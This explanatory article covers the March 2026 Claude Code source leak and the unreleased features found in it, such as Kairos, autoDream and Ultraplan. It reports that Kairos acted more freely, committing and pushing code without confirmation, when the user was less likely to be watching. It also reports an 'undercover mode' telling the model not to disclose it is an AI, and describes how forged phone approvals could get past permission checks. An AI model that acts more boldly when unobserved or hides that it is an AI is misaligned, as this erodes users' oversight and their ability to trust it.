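# Unreleased Anthropic features reported after the March 2026 Claude Code leak

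## The leak and what unreleased code can show

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Within hours developers had copied the code and started to search it. They found unannounced features, including Kairos, an always-on assistant; autoDream, a process that tidies the agent's memory; Ultraplan, which sends long planning jobs to the cloud; and Buddy, a virtual pet for the terminal. In April commentators added two claims that did not come from the source code to what they called the Anthropic leaks. They said that the company was preparing an app builder inside Claude and that its model Opus 4.6 had got worse.

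Claude Code runs in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, and a Claude model directs the program as it reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's machine. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything around the model: the loop that keeps it working, its tools, its memory and its permission checks. Anthropic accidentally published the harness. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stayed private. *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the code of the claude.ai website also stayed private. The absence of the website's code matters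 for the app builder, which commentators placed inside Claude's own interface.

### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. Its programmers write in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with extra checks. Before release, a tool called a bundler combines and compresses their files, shortens names and removes comments. The resulting program runs normally but is hard to read. The bundler can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original and can contain the original in full. Companies with closed code don't publish these files. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8 MB source map, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026).

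Accounts differ on what the file held. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on packaging errors, and *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, by the security company Trend Micro, both describe a source map that contained the whole source text. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) denies this and says the map only pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* also mentions the archive. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* says the map contained the text and the archive held a second copy, which fits most of the reporting.

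The source map was published because nobody excluded it from the package. Claude Code's bundler is part of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that Anthropic owns, and Bun writes source maps unless a developer turns them off. Early explanations put some of the blame on a known bug in Bun, and both Xie and NodeSource repeat this. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, rejected that explanation because the bug affects Bun's development server for web pages, which Claude Code does not use. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a blog post, includes his reply. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, also called the bug unrelated. He wrote on X that releases involved several manual steps "and we didn't do one of the steps correctly", according to The Times of India's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of $2.5 billion coding tool, makes a 'clarification'*. Cherny and Sumner were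 in a position to know, so the bug theory is probably wrong. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, suggested to Nolan that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, spotted the file and posted a download link on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March. The article *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March. The release and the post may well have happened on the same night, since 4:23 a.m. in New York is 1:23 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

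Reports usually put the leak at about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in about 1,900 files. Botmonster Tech gives the exact file count as 1,906, while Nolan and Axios round the line count to 500,000. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a post, is the one outlier, with a title that gives the total as 163,000 lines, less than a third of the usual figure. Line counts vary depending on whether they leave out comments, blank lines or generated files, but this alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

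Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. A spokesperson told several outlets that a Claude Code release had included some internal source code but no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Anthropic withdrew the version from npm and sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which applied it to about 8,100 repositories. The next day, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies. The code remained in circulation, and Barbaste and colleagues were still working from a snapshot of it in July. Nolan noted that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and InfoQ reported that the 2026 leak was the third error of its kind.

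Some developers thought the leak mattered little, because anyone could already download the compressed program and read it with patience, and the instructions it gives the model were in plain text. InfoQ quotes this objection and partly agrees with it. The objection is fair for released features but much weaker for unreleased ones, because the bundler had removed much of their code from the public download.

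### How a feature can be in the code but not in the product

Programmers often add unfinished work to a product's code and keep it switched off with a feature flag. Claude Code had several kinds of flag, and Kairos, the assistant mode, shows how they combine.

Suppose Kairos has its own files, and the rest of the program checks a flag named Kairos before calling on them. When Anthropic builds the program for release, Bun replaces each check with "true" or "false". In the public build the value is "false", so the code behind the check can never run, and Bun deletes it along with the files that only Kairos needed. *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, a guide to the leaked source, stresses that such features are absent from the public download rather than hidden in it. No user could have switched Kairos on by changing a setting. The original source dates from before the build and still contains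 the code for both values of the flag, so the leak showed much that years of studying the public program could not have shown.

Employee-only branches work the same way. A value in each build marks it as meant for Anthropic's staff or for outsiders, and the bundler deletes the staff branches from the outside version. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, another reading of the source, counts at least 291 checks of this value in more than 143 files. Staff builds had extra tools and extra instructions for the model.

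Code included in a build may still not run until a server enables it. When Claude Code starts, it fetches values from GrowthBook, a service for managing feature flags, and those values determine what runs. Anthropic can use them to release a feature to a few users first, compare two groups of users, or turn a feature off without publishing a new version. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* puts the number of these server flags at more than 500, and one of them controlled scheduled runs of Kairos. A build could therefore contain Kairos without ever running its scheduled jobs. Some features also depended on the user's subscription.

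Some names in the code are stubs, placeholders with little or nothing behind them that a programmer leaves to mark where something will go or used to be. From outside, it is hard to tell a stub from a small but complete switch. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, a chapter of an online book about the leaked code, lists a flag called Torch that appears only once in the source, apparently for a command. The chapter describes the flag's purpose as unclear, so it offers little basis for a forecast.

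### The figure of 44

Much of the coverage put the number of hidden features at 44. The earliest dated use of the figure is from the first day, in a newsletter of 31 March, *Anthropic just leaked Claude Code's entire source code* (Dominguez, 2026), but it is unclear who first counted to 44. It is also unclear what the number counts. The newsletter's subtitle reads "44 hidden features. 20 unshipped", while its text says all 44 flags cover features that Anthropic had built but not shipped. The second reading spread more widely. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline of the affair, refers to "44 unreleased feature flags", and NodeSource describes 44 flags for finished but unreleased functions.

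A catalogue called *Hidden Features* starts from the same 44 and says that some of them had shipped. It lists 10 shipped features, 11 unshipped, 8 internal and one joke feature, for a total of 30, which leaves 14 unaccounted for. The shipped group includes the tools for running commands and editing files, which are ordinary, publicly known parts of Claude Code. Without that group, 20 entries remain, which matches the number in Dominguez's subtitle, possibly by coincidence.

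Closer readings of the source found more flags. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* and *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* both count 89 build-time flags. But the second work names eight of them as a sample, and five of those are missing from the first work's full list, so the two agree less than the matching totals suggest. An altered copy of Claude Code that appeared after the leak advertised 54 unlocked experimental flags.

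Whichever total is right, it counts switches, many of which have nothing to do with products. Two of the 89 only detect which version of a standard Linux library a computer uses, and another logs slow operations. Of the 15 build-time flags in *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands*, four guard features that the public build already had. Axios wrote more cautiously of "dozens" of flags and cited an Anthropic spokesperson. Its examples included remote control of Claude from a phone, which it noted Claude Code users already had. A figure near 20 is a better estimate of the number of substantial unreleased features than 44, but it is still uncertain.

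Much of the rest is internal tools and defences. The best known is undercover mode, which Anthropic's staff use when they contribute to public code repositories. It instructs the model to keep internal codenames, unreleased version numbers and the name Claude Code out of its contributions, and not to mention that it is an AI. Staff can force the mode on but not off. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, thought it reasonable to hide codenames but objected to making the model "actively pretend to be human". His criticism appears in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*; the magazine asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply. Other code guards against distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's recorded output. One measure can add fake tool definitions to the traffic to spoil the recordings, and another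 replaces some of the model's linking text with signed summaries.

### What a flag establishes

A flag with working code behind it shows that someone at Anthropic wrote that code and that it was still in the codebase when version 2.1.88 was released. For a large feature, that is solid evidence of deliberate effort. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* counts 154 mentions of the Kairos flag in at least 15 source files; VentureBeat reports more than 150. By contrast, 42 of the 89 flags appear only once or twice.

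The chapter that supplies these counts warns against reading them as an order of release. A high count may just mean that a feature touches many parts of the program and will take a long time to fit in, and a flag may belong to a prototype, an experiment on two groups of users, or an idea that the team has dropped. Dominguez, by contrast, told readers "It is all built" and said that Anthropic was releasing one of the finished features every two weeks. The code does not support this claim, because it has no record of which features passed testing, what they cost to run, or whether the people in charge still wanted them. According to The Times of India, Cherny said after the leak that Anthropic had not decided whether to ship even Kairos, the flag with the highest count.

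Launch dates in unreleased code are also unreliable. The code for Buddy, the terminal pet, included them, but a date in source code shows only what someone planned when they wrote it.

Design is even less certain, partly because readers of the same code describe the same feature differently. *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* describes Kairos as a background agent that wakes at intervals, *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* as an internal system for scheduling and managing tasks, and *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* as only scheduled runs of the agent. These descriptions overlap, and each may rest on a different part of the code. Accounts of the codename Capybara disagree more sharply. VentureBeat took the code as confirmation that Capybara was a variant of Claude 4.6. According to Nolan, a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally exposed a few days earlier used the name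 for a new, more expensive tier of model above Opus. Anyone with a copy of the source can confirm that the name is there, but readers had to interpret what it referred to, and they were working fast.

### Code, screenshots and user reports

Claims about unreleased Anthropic features in the spring of 2026 rested on three kinds of evidence, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Kairos, autoDream, Ultraplan and Buddy are all code findings, which rest on the source code that Anthropic published on 31 March. Anthropic confirmed that the code was its own, and thousands of people had copies, so a false claim about its contents would soon have been exposed. The weakness, as noted above, is that the code shows what someone wrote but not what the company intended.

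A screenshot claim is based on images posted online whose origin outsiders could not check. The images may show a real test version, an early mock-up or a forgery. Even a genuine screenshot shows only the interface and reveals little about whether the feature works. The app builder, which commentators named "Claude Builder", began as a screenshot claim.

User reports describe what people say they experienced or measured. Such reports can be right, and many independent ones provide some evidence, but users see only a model's answers, so they cannot tell whether the company changed the model, the settings around it or nothing at all. The supposed decline of Opus 4.6 is a claim of this kind.

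Coverage mixed the three together within about two weeks. Nearly 3,000 Anthropic files, including the draft post about a coming model, Mythos, were exposed in late March. The source code followed on 31 March. The app-builder screenshots appeared on X on 12 April, and over the next two days commentators shared them alongside complaints about Opus 4.6. By then "the Anthropic leaks" had become a running story, and new material was treated as part of it. An article by Geeky Gadgets, based on a video from the channel Universe of AI, presents the builder, a set of Mythos benchmark scores and the reported decline of Opus 4.6 all as products of Anthropic's "recent leaks", although the complaints about Opus 4.6 concerned the model's answers and were not leaks.

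The merger made the April claims seem more credible than they were. Anthropic had confirmed the source leak on the day it happened, so a reader who saw the builder reported under the same name could reasonably assume that it also came from published code. There was little reason to expect it there, since the leaked source belonged to the terminal program and the screenshots showed an app-building screen inside Claude. Among the 89 flags in *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline*, the closest match by name is one for building Claude apps. It controls access to a skill, a packaged set of instructions for the agent, and appears once in the source. Geeky Gadgets told readers that Anthropic had verified none of the material, but only towards the end of the article, after several paragraphs on what the builder would do.

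## Kairos and autoDream: an always-on assistant and its memory

Claude Code ordinarily works on a developer's request and then waits for the next one. Kairos was meant to keep the agent active between requests, so that it could look for work, do it and contact the developer when it had something to report. autoDream is narrower in scope and tidies the notes that Claude Code saves about a project.

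Some accounts of the leak treated autoDream as part of Kairos. *Inside Claude Code* calls it the "logic system" of Kairos, and the blogger oldeucryptoboi, in *The Claude Code Leak*, describes it as a sub-process. A programmer's comment in *source dump of claude code*, a public copy of the leaked source, contradicts both. According to the comment, which is at the top of the file containing autoDream's instructions, the instructions have their own file so that autoDream "ships independently of KAIROS".

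Anthropic left Kairos out of public builds but had already included autoDream, which stayed off until a server enabled it. On 26 March, five days before the leak, Sawers (2026) reported in *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* that users had found a toggle for autoDream in the memory menu of version 2.1.83.

### What kept Kairos running

*Kairos*, a teardown of the source, gives the most detailed account of the mode. The name comes from the Greek for "the right moment". One build-time flag, off in public builds, controlled the whole mode, and five others controlled parts of it: short messages to the user, chat channels, nightly memory work, push notifications and events from GitHub. In builds that contained Kairos, the program also checked with Anthropic's server at startup that the user was entitled to it, unless it was launched with the `--assistant` option.

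Before starting, the program checked that the user had accepted the project folder as trusted and that the session was not another agent's helper. It then set up a team of agents and added a block of assistant instructions to the system prompt, the text a model receives before any conversation.

Kairos stayed active through ticks, short automatic prompts that replace a user message. The program sent a tick when proactive mode was on, the user had not paused it and no other command was waiting. A throttle limited how often ticks were sent. According to Claude Code Internals' *Proactive Mode (KAIROS)*, the model had to respond to each tick by looking for useful work, such as files to read, tests to run or changes to make, and it was instructed to act rather than ask. If it found nothing, it had to call a sleep tool and was not allowed to write remarks such as "still waiting". The sleep tool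 returned control to the program until the next tick or command.

Kairos gave the model more freedom when the developer had another window in front of the terminal and was less likely to be watching. With the terminal in front, the model showed options and asked before large changes. With another window in front, it could explore, decide, commit changes to the project's history and push them to the shared repository, all without confirmation.

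Besides ticks, the program had a scheduler that could start work by running prompts once or repeatedly at set times. *KAIROS*, another analysis of the code, reports that the scheduler could hold up to 50 jobs, that jobs expired after seven days by default, and that the program could save them to a file so they survived a restart. The analysis also describes remote triggers, which Claude Code would register on Anthropic's servers instead of the developer's machine.

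An agent that runs all day must not block its user, and the code dealt with this in two places. In Kairos, every subagent ran in the background and reported back when it finished. Otherwise, according to the teardown, if several scheduled jobs were overdue, their subagents would run one after another, and the developer could type nothing until the last had finished. The code also dealt with slow terminal commands, but accounts differ on how. oldeucryptoboi writes that Kairos had a "15-second blocking budget" and deferred actions that would exceed it. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a post subtitled "What the Community Actually Found Inside", describes Kairos as moving blocking tasks to the background. The second description fits the teardown better, since the teardown lists background commands among the things that Kairos switched on automatically. If so, a long test run would have continued in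 the background instead of being deferred.

Claude Code normally edits its memory file, MEMORY.md, as it works, but in Kairos it only added lines to a daily log. A nightly job named `/dream` then condensed the logs into files by topic and a fresh MEMORY.md. At midnight the program notified the model that the date had changed but left the stored memory instructions as they were, so Anthropic's servers could reuse text they had already processed, which is cheaper than processing it again.

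### How Kairos reached the user

A developer away from the terminal won't see what an agent prints there, so Kairos had to use a message tool to tell the user anything, and the program hid its ordinary text. Other tools sent files, pushed notifications to the user's devices and subscribed to pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review). In oldeucryptoboi's example, a reviewer's comment on a pull request wakes Kairos, which drafts a fix and asks the developer whether to apply it. This is probably an illustration, because the teardown describes only the subscription to pull-request events.

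Messages could also reach a session from Discord, Slack, SMS, iMessage or Telegram, through connections called channels. An incoming message woke a sleeping agent within a second. Before accepting a channel, the program made seven checks, including whether a master switch on Anthropic's server was on, whether the policy of the user's organisation allowed it, and whether the channel program was on an approved list.

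Channels could also carry permission requests. When the agent needed approval to use a tool, it could send the request to the user's phone with a five-letter code, and the user would reply with yes or no and the code. Anthropic had this off by default. The teardown notes that an attacker who takes over a channel program on the approved list can make it forge approvals for its own requests.

The `claude assistant` command let the developer connect a terminal to a running Kairos session. The teardown calls this connection read-only, although the developer could also send messages through it.

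### Which parts of Kairos were in the leak

The leaked source did not contain all of Kairos. The teardown marks five modules as build artifacts, meaning that the rest of the program refers to them by name but their own source is missing. This is probably because the bundler dropped the files that only Kairos used, while the checks for Kairos remained in shared files that every build needs.

| Part of Kairos | Code in the leaked source | Present only as a reference |
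|---|---|---|
| Startup | The order of the checks | The server check itself; the assistant's extra instructions; the setup of its team |
| Ticks | The code that sends them | The module that turns proactive mode on, off or to pause |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler | |
| Memory | The daily logs and the instructions for condensing them | |
| Messages to the user | The message tool and its two permission checks | |
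| Channels | The seven checks and the approvals by phone | |
| Joining a running session | The loading of past events | The search for running sessions and the menu to choose one |

The tools for push notifications and pull requests are less certain, because the teardown gives their names and flags but no source file for either.

The most important gap is Anthropic's instructions to the model about its role as an assistant, which were in one of the missing modules. Claude Code Internals describes the rules on ticks, sleep and terminal focus, but these belong to proactive mode, which Kairos shared but which had its own flag. The evidence for how the parts connected is therefore stronger than the evidence for how Kairos would have behaved over a working day.

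### The April teaser and the May launch

Readers took two of the dates that circulated with the leak as a launch plan for Kairos. *Claude Code Source Leak*, the post that put the leak at 163,000 lines, says the Kairos code refers to a teaser window of 1–7 April 2026 and a full launch in May. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the same dates on the day of the leak, but for Buddy, the terminal pet, and added that the May launch would begin with Anthropic's employees.

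The code supports PiunikaWeb's account of the teaser. *Feature Discovery & Teaser*, a tutorial on the Buddy files, quotes the function that checks the date, `isBuddyTeaserWindow`, which returns "true" only from 1 to 7 April 2026. The code that uses this function checks the Buddy flag, then checks that the user has no pet yet, and then shows the text `/buddy` in rainbow colours, none of which concerns Kairos.

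The May date has weaker support because the function does not mention May, and PiunikaWeb attributes the date to "leaked notes" without quoting them. If the notes exist as described, they also concern Buddy. The code therefore contains no launch date for Kairos, and forecasts that it would arrive in May 2026 came from confusing it with Buddy. The two features were easy to confuse because they often appeared next to each other in short lists of findings.

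### When autoDream runs

autoDream builds on a feature that Anthropic had added in February 2026, auto memory, which lets Claude Code write its own notes about a project. *How Claude Dreams*, an analysis of the module, compares the two to sticky notes and a notebook. After each exchange with the user, one process looks at the latest messages and saves anything worth keeping, for example that a project uses Bun and not npm. autoDream comes along later and reorganises what has piled up.

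The program considers a tidy-up after every exchange, so it has to be able to say no cheaply. *Dream*, a case study of the same code, sets out the order of the checks:

1. Is the feature on? The program has the answer in memory.
2. Have at least 24 hours passed? The program reads the time stamp of a single file.
3. Have ten minutes passed since it last counted sessions? This keeps it from counting again after every message.
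4. Has the user worked in at least five sessions? The program looks through the project's saved transcripts.
5. Is another copy of Claude Code already tidying the same notes?

The values of 24 hours and five sessions are defaults, and Anthropic's server can change them.

*How Claude Dreams*, *KAIROS* and Claude Fast's *Claude Code Dreams* all count the 24 hours from the last tidy-up, and the code confirms this. The program reads the time stamp of a lock file, which records when autoDream last ran. The function that counts sessions, which *source dump of claude code* also reproduces, counts from that time. *Claude Code Source Leak*, the post on the community's findings, mistakenly says that autoDream starts after five sessions and "24 hours of silence", which would mean that the developer has to stop working for a day. Silence cannot start a tidy-up, because the program only checks after an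 exchange with the user.

The counting function counts only sessions from the current project folder that have changed since the last tidy-up, including old ones that the user has reopened. It leaves out the session in progress.

For example, a developer might open three sessions a day in one project, at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00, and work for an hour in each. On Monday, autoDream runs just after 9:00, following the first exchange. The developer keeps working in that session, so its transcript changes after the run and the session counts towards the next one. By Tuesday morning the 24 hours have passed, but the program counts only Monday's three sessions because it ignores the one in progress. It counts four at 13:00 and five at 17:00, when autoDream starts after the first exchange, about 32 hours after the previous run. If the developer had closed Monday's first session as soon as autoDream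 started, that session would not have counted and the next run would have come on Wednesday at 9:00.

For this developer, the number of sessions determines the timing, and a tidy-up happens a little less often than every day and a half. For someone who opens ten sessions a day, the 24 hours would be the limit. Under the "silence" reading, the developer in the example would get no tidy-up during a working week, because the longest break, from 18:00 to 9:00, is only 15 hours.

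The lock file also prevents collisions between copies of Claude Code. When autoDream starts, the program writes its process number into the file, and other copies leave the notes alone if that process is still running. After an hour, another copy may take over anyway, in case the first has crashed. If a run fails, the program restores the old time stamp so that it can try again soon.

### What autoDream does to the notes

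A subagent does the work. It can read and search any file, including the project's code and the transcripts of past sessions, and it can run read-only terminal commands, such as listing files or searching text. It can edit files only in the memory folder, where it can empty a file but not delete it. *Dream* adds that the subagent runs inside the same program as the main session and reuses text that Anthropic's servers have already processed. *How Claude Dreams* puts the price of such text at about a tenth of the normal rate, which keeps the runs cheap.

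Claude Fast reproduces the subagent's full instructions, which divide the work into four phases. The subagent first lists the memory folder, reads MEMORY.md and skims the topic files, so that it improves existing notes instead of duplicating them.

Then the subagent gathers new information, starting with any daily logs. These exist only in the assistant layout that Kairos used, which shows that the two features shared their instructions even though autoDream could ship alone. Next, the subagent looks at notes that no longer match the code. It leaves transcripts for last because they are very long, and its instructions are to search them only for specific terms it already suspects are important.

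In the third phase it rewrites the notes. If three sessions each recorded the same quirk of a build command, it combines the three notes into one. If a project has moved from one web framework to another, it removes the note that names the old one. It also replaces relative dates with calendar dates, so that a note like "yesterday we decided to use Redis" still makes sense a month later.

Finally, the subagent prunes MEMORY.md, which is an index of notes stored in other files. The file must stay under 200 lines because Claude Code loads only that many when a session starts. The subagent removes links to outdated notes, moves long entries into topic files and adds links to new ones. If two files disagree, it is supposed to find and correct the wrong one. Claude Fast reports that autoDream once went through the notes from 913 sessions in eight to nine minutes.

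Unlike Kairos, autoDream was essentially complete in the leaked source. *Dream* reports that it had about 500 lines of working code, with a progress display for the user and procedures for handling crashes.

### The case for the design and the objections to it

autoDream is meant to address a problem that users of coding agents already had. An agent that saves notes after every exchange soon has many of them, and some become false as the project changes. The software engineer John Rice, whom Sawers quotes, described such memories as "bloated with noise, contradictions, and stale context". Because Claude Code loads its memory index at the start of each session, an outdated note can mislead it repeatedly. autoDream cleans up the notes between sessions, and only after enough new material has come in, which spreads out the work.

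Kairos applies the same reasoning to tasks instead of notes. Developers spend much of their day waiting for tests or reviewers, and an agent that notices a finished test run or a new comment could use that time. *KAIROS* compares the agent to "a background teammate".

The most serious objection to Kairos is that it could act unattended in ways that affect other people. Under the instructions that Claude Code Internals describes, it could push code to a shared repository without asking whenever the terminal was out of focus. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the plans for background agents as a hazard. It cites no actual harm but lists security breaches, privacy violations and loss of user control as plausible. One report behind the entry is about a platform named Conway, not Kairos,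 so the assessment applies to always-on agents more generally.

The code did contain safeguards. The user had to trust the folder, could pause the agent, and could connect to a running session to see what it was doing. Anthropic could turn off parts of the mode from its server. These measures limit who can run Kairos and for how long, but they do little to prevent a single bad decision made while the user is away. Requiring approval for every push would address that, but would remove much of the convenience. Anthropic may have had stricter rules for Kairos than for proactive mode, since the missing modules include the assistant's own instructions.

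Both features raise privacy concerns. Kairos kept a daily log of its work, and autoDream reads old transcripts that may contain things a developer mentioned once and did not expect to see again. The notes are plain text files on the developer's own machine, which anyone with access can open and correct, and the memory menu has a switch for autoDream. The subagent writes only to the memory folder, which protects the project from damage but does not protect the user's privacy, because the subagent can still read widely and the model has to process whatever it reads.

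*How Claude Dreams* raises the third objection itself. Language models sometimes make things up when they combine texts, so a tidy-up could add a detail that no session contained, or "correct" a true note into a false one. The paper answers that autoDream is idempotent, meaning that it gives the same result however often it runs. A later tidy-up will look at the same files and may repair the mistake.

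This answer is too optimistic. A model that rewrites text will not produce the same result each time, and a repair needs some evidence that the note is wrong. Suppose two notes give different port numbers, one for a test server and one for the live server, and autoDream merges them into one wrong entry. The next run finds a single note with no contradiction. To catch the error, it would have to notice a mismatch with the code or happen to search the old transcripts for the right term. *Dream* says the worst case is "a delayed retry, never data corruption", but this covers crashes, not bad merges. A better safeguard would keep the old notes until somebody had approved the new ones, as Anthropic did in the version it announced in May.

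### What Anthropic had released by December 2026

By late 2026 Claude Code could do several of the things that readers had found in the Kairos code. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 covers background sessions, which continue without an open terminal. A developer can attach to one, read its logs or stop it. This resembles the `claude assistant` command but is narrower, because Kairos was supposed to find work for itself and a background session alone does not. The changelog doesn't connect the feature to Kairos.

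Scheduling is more closely linked to the leaked code. Soldani (2026) checked Claude Code 2.1.322 against Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026. His *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a `/loop` command for repeated work within a session, routines that run in Anthropic's cloud, and channels that push outside events into a session. The teardown of Kairos lists `/loop` and channels under the same names, which ties both directly to the leaked source. The match doesn't show that either was secret in March, and the teardown marks the channels flag as external, which suggests that outside users may already have had it. Cloud routines, which users manage with a `/schedule` command, resemble the remote triggers in *KAIROS*. Both store jobs on Anthropic's servers and probably come from the same line of work, but neither Soldani nor the changelog connects them.

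Soldani's warnings about routines show that the objection to unattended action continued after the leak. A routine runs with every credential the user has connected, and in some configurations an automatic classifier approves its actions instead of a person. He advises a design review before anyone activates a routine.

Claude Code sessions can also send messages to each other. The changelog mentions replies between sessions through Anthropic's desktop program, and Soldani has a section on the subject. This only loosely resembles Kairos. The community-findings post lists "team coordination" among Kairos's abilities, but that could equally describe Claude Code's other features for running several agents at once.

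autoDream itself remained in an odd position. Claude Fast wrote that Anthropic had "quietly shipped" it without an announcement, and that some users saw it switched on in the memory menu. In July 2026 Mythos, a reference site, still described `/dream`, the command that starts a tidy-up by hand, as undocumented.

The official product that most closely resembles autoDream is "dreaming", which Anthropic launched on 6 May 2026 in Claude Managed Agents, a separate service for developers who build their own agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) is now dated 19 May, but SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the launch on 6 May. Like autoDream, dreaming reviews past sessions, merges duplicate entries and replaces outdated ones. It can also compare the sessions of several agents to find mistakes they share.

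autoDream edits its only copy of the old notes, whereas a dream can leave the original intact. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the feature, a developer starts a dream with a request that names one memory store and between 1 and 100 sessions. The result goes into a new store, so the developer can compare it with the original and discard it. By August 2026, Anthropic had added an option to write into the original store instead, but a separate store was still the default and the feature was still in research preview.

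Descriptions also differ on what starts a dream. The announcement describes dreaming as a scheduled process. *ZenBrain* (2026), a paper on agent memory, originally repeated this and cited the documentation. Its list of corrections notes that the documentation describes a job started by a request and mentions no schedule. Both descriptions can be correct if a developer's program sends the request at fixed times.

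Evidence that dreaming helps is thin. Anthropic reports that Harvey, which uses Managed Agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. That is hard to interpret without the starting rate or the number of tasks, since the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026), which proposes a rival system called MemDream, objects that dreaming never tests whether the reorganised notes improve later searches. MemDream invents questions a user might ask and checks its changes against them. That objection is fair, and it also applies to autoDream. The paper also says that deletions in Claude's version are permanent, but this is wrong for the default setting, which keeps the original store.

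Neither the announcement nor the documentation mentions autoDream or the leak. A common origin is likely, but this is inferred only from the shared name and near-identical task.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026, comes closest to the idea of Kairos as an always-present colleague. Team members can give it tasks in Slack, the workplace chat service, and take over each other's unfinished ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, describes an "ambient" setting in which it follows up on forgotten threads and passes on news without being asked. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* reports that it has persistent memory and uses the phrase "always-on Claude", which PiunikaWeb had used for Kairos in March.

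Claude Tag also addresses the privacy objection, which the Kairos code did not. Administrators decide which tools, data and memories Claude may use in each channel, so that what it learns from the personnel department does not reach the engineers. They can also set spending limits.

Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company sees Claude Tag as "an evolution of Claude Code". The quote does not link Claude Tag to the leaked code, and Nolan's article does not mention Kairos. Kairos ran for one developer, in one project folder, and used the developer's own terminal, while Claude Tag has a shared identity that a whole company can use. Anthropic may have reused parts of Kairos to build Claude Tag, or the two may be separate attempts at an assistant that doesn't wait for instructions.

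## Ultraplan, coordinator mode and the multi-repository window

Ultraplan and coordinator mode are meant for a single request that is too big for one agent in one terminal, whereas Kairos and autoDream work between a developer's requests. Ultraplan moves the planning to Anthropic's cloud, while coordinator mode splits the work among several agents. Readers found both in the leaked code. The claim that Claude's coding tools would get one window for several repositories came from screenshots in April.

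### How Ultraplan worked

Claude Code could already plan before the leak. In plan mode, Claude studies the code and proposes a plan, and it changes nothing until the developer approves. This is useful for large jobs, because a mistake is easier to fix in a plan than in dozens of edited files. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Ultraplan* illustrates the drawbacks with a migration that touches 40 files across three services. The developer can't use the prompt for the minutes it takes Claude to finish the plan. Review is awkward too, because the developer has to respond to the whole plan at once, even if only one section is wrong.

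The developer of that migration could start Ultraplan by typing `/ultraplan` with a description of the job, using the word "ultraplan" anywhere in an ordinary prompt, or sending a plan already drafted in the terminal to the cloud for more work. According to dsebastien's notes on Anthropic's documentation, the first two methods opened a confirmation dialog, so mentioning the word did not by itself start a cloud job.

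Claude Code then started a session on Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud. There, Claude read the repository and drafted the plan while the terminal stayed free. A status indicator in the terminal showed whether Claude was still researching, had a question or had finished. The developer opened the draft in a browser and commented on highlighted passages, and Claude revised the plan until the developer approved it.

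*Claude Code's Ultraplan Bridges the Gap Between Planning and Execution* describes two routes from there. Claude could carry out the plan in the same cloud session, and the developer then reviewed the changes and opened a pull request from the browser. Or the plan could return to the developer's machine, which Anthropic called teleporting. The developer could then add it to the current conversation, start a new session with only the plan, or save it to a file. The local route suited work that depended on internal tools or test systems outside the cloud.

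Some readers of the leaked code had described a more ambitious feature. A second article titled *Inside Claude Code*, by the blog AI Code to Success, says that an unreleased "Opus 4.6/4.7 model" would spend 30 minutes simulating several possible courses for a project. Opus 4.6 was already available at the time, and Claude Fast names it as the model behind Ultraplan. Anthropic's changelog (2026) first lists Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

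The 30 minutes seem more likely to be an upper limit than the usual length of a run. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Ultraplan feature moves task planning to the cloud* cites Thariq, an Anthropic employee, who wrote on X that Ultraplan used roughly as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as the earlier plan mode. A model that worked through several possible futures for half an hour would normally use far more. The released feature drafted one plan and revised it.

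### Where Ultraplan could break, and its removal

Ultraplan required a GitHub repository and an account for Claude Code on the web. It did not work for customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

A run could also stall if Claude had a question about the migration, because the developer had to notice the indicator and answer in the browser. Starting Ultraplan disconnected Remote Control, which lets a developer steer a local session from a phone or browser. Claude Almanac explains that both features used the same web interface and only one could connect at a time. If the developer stopped a run early, Claude Code archived the cloud session and saved nothing to the terminal.

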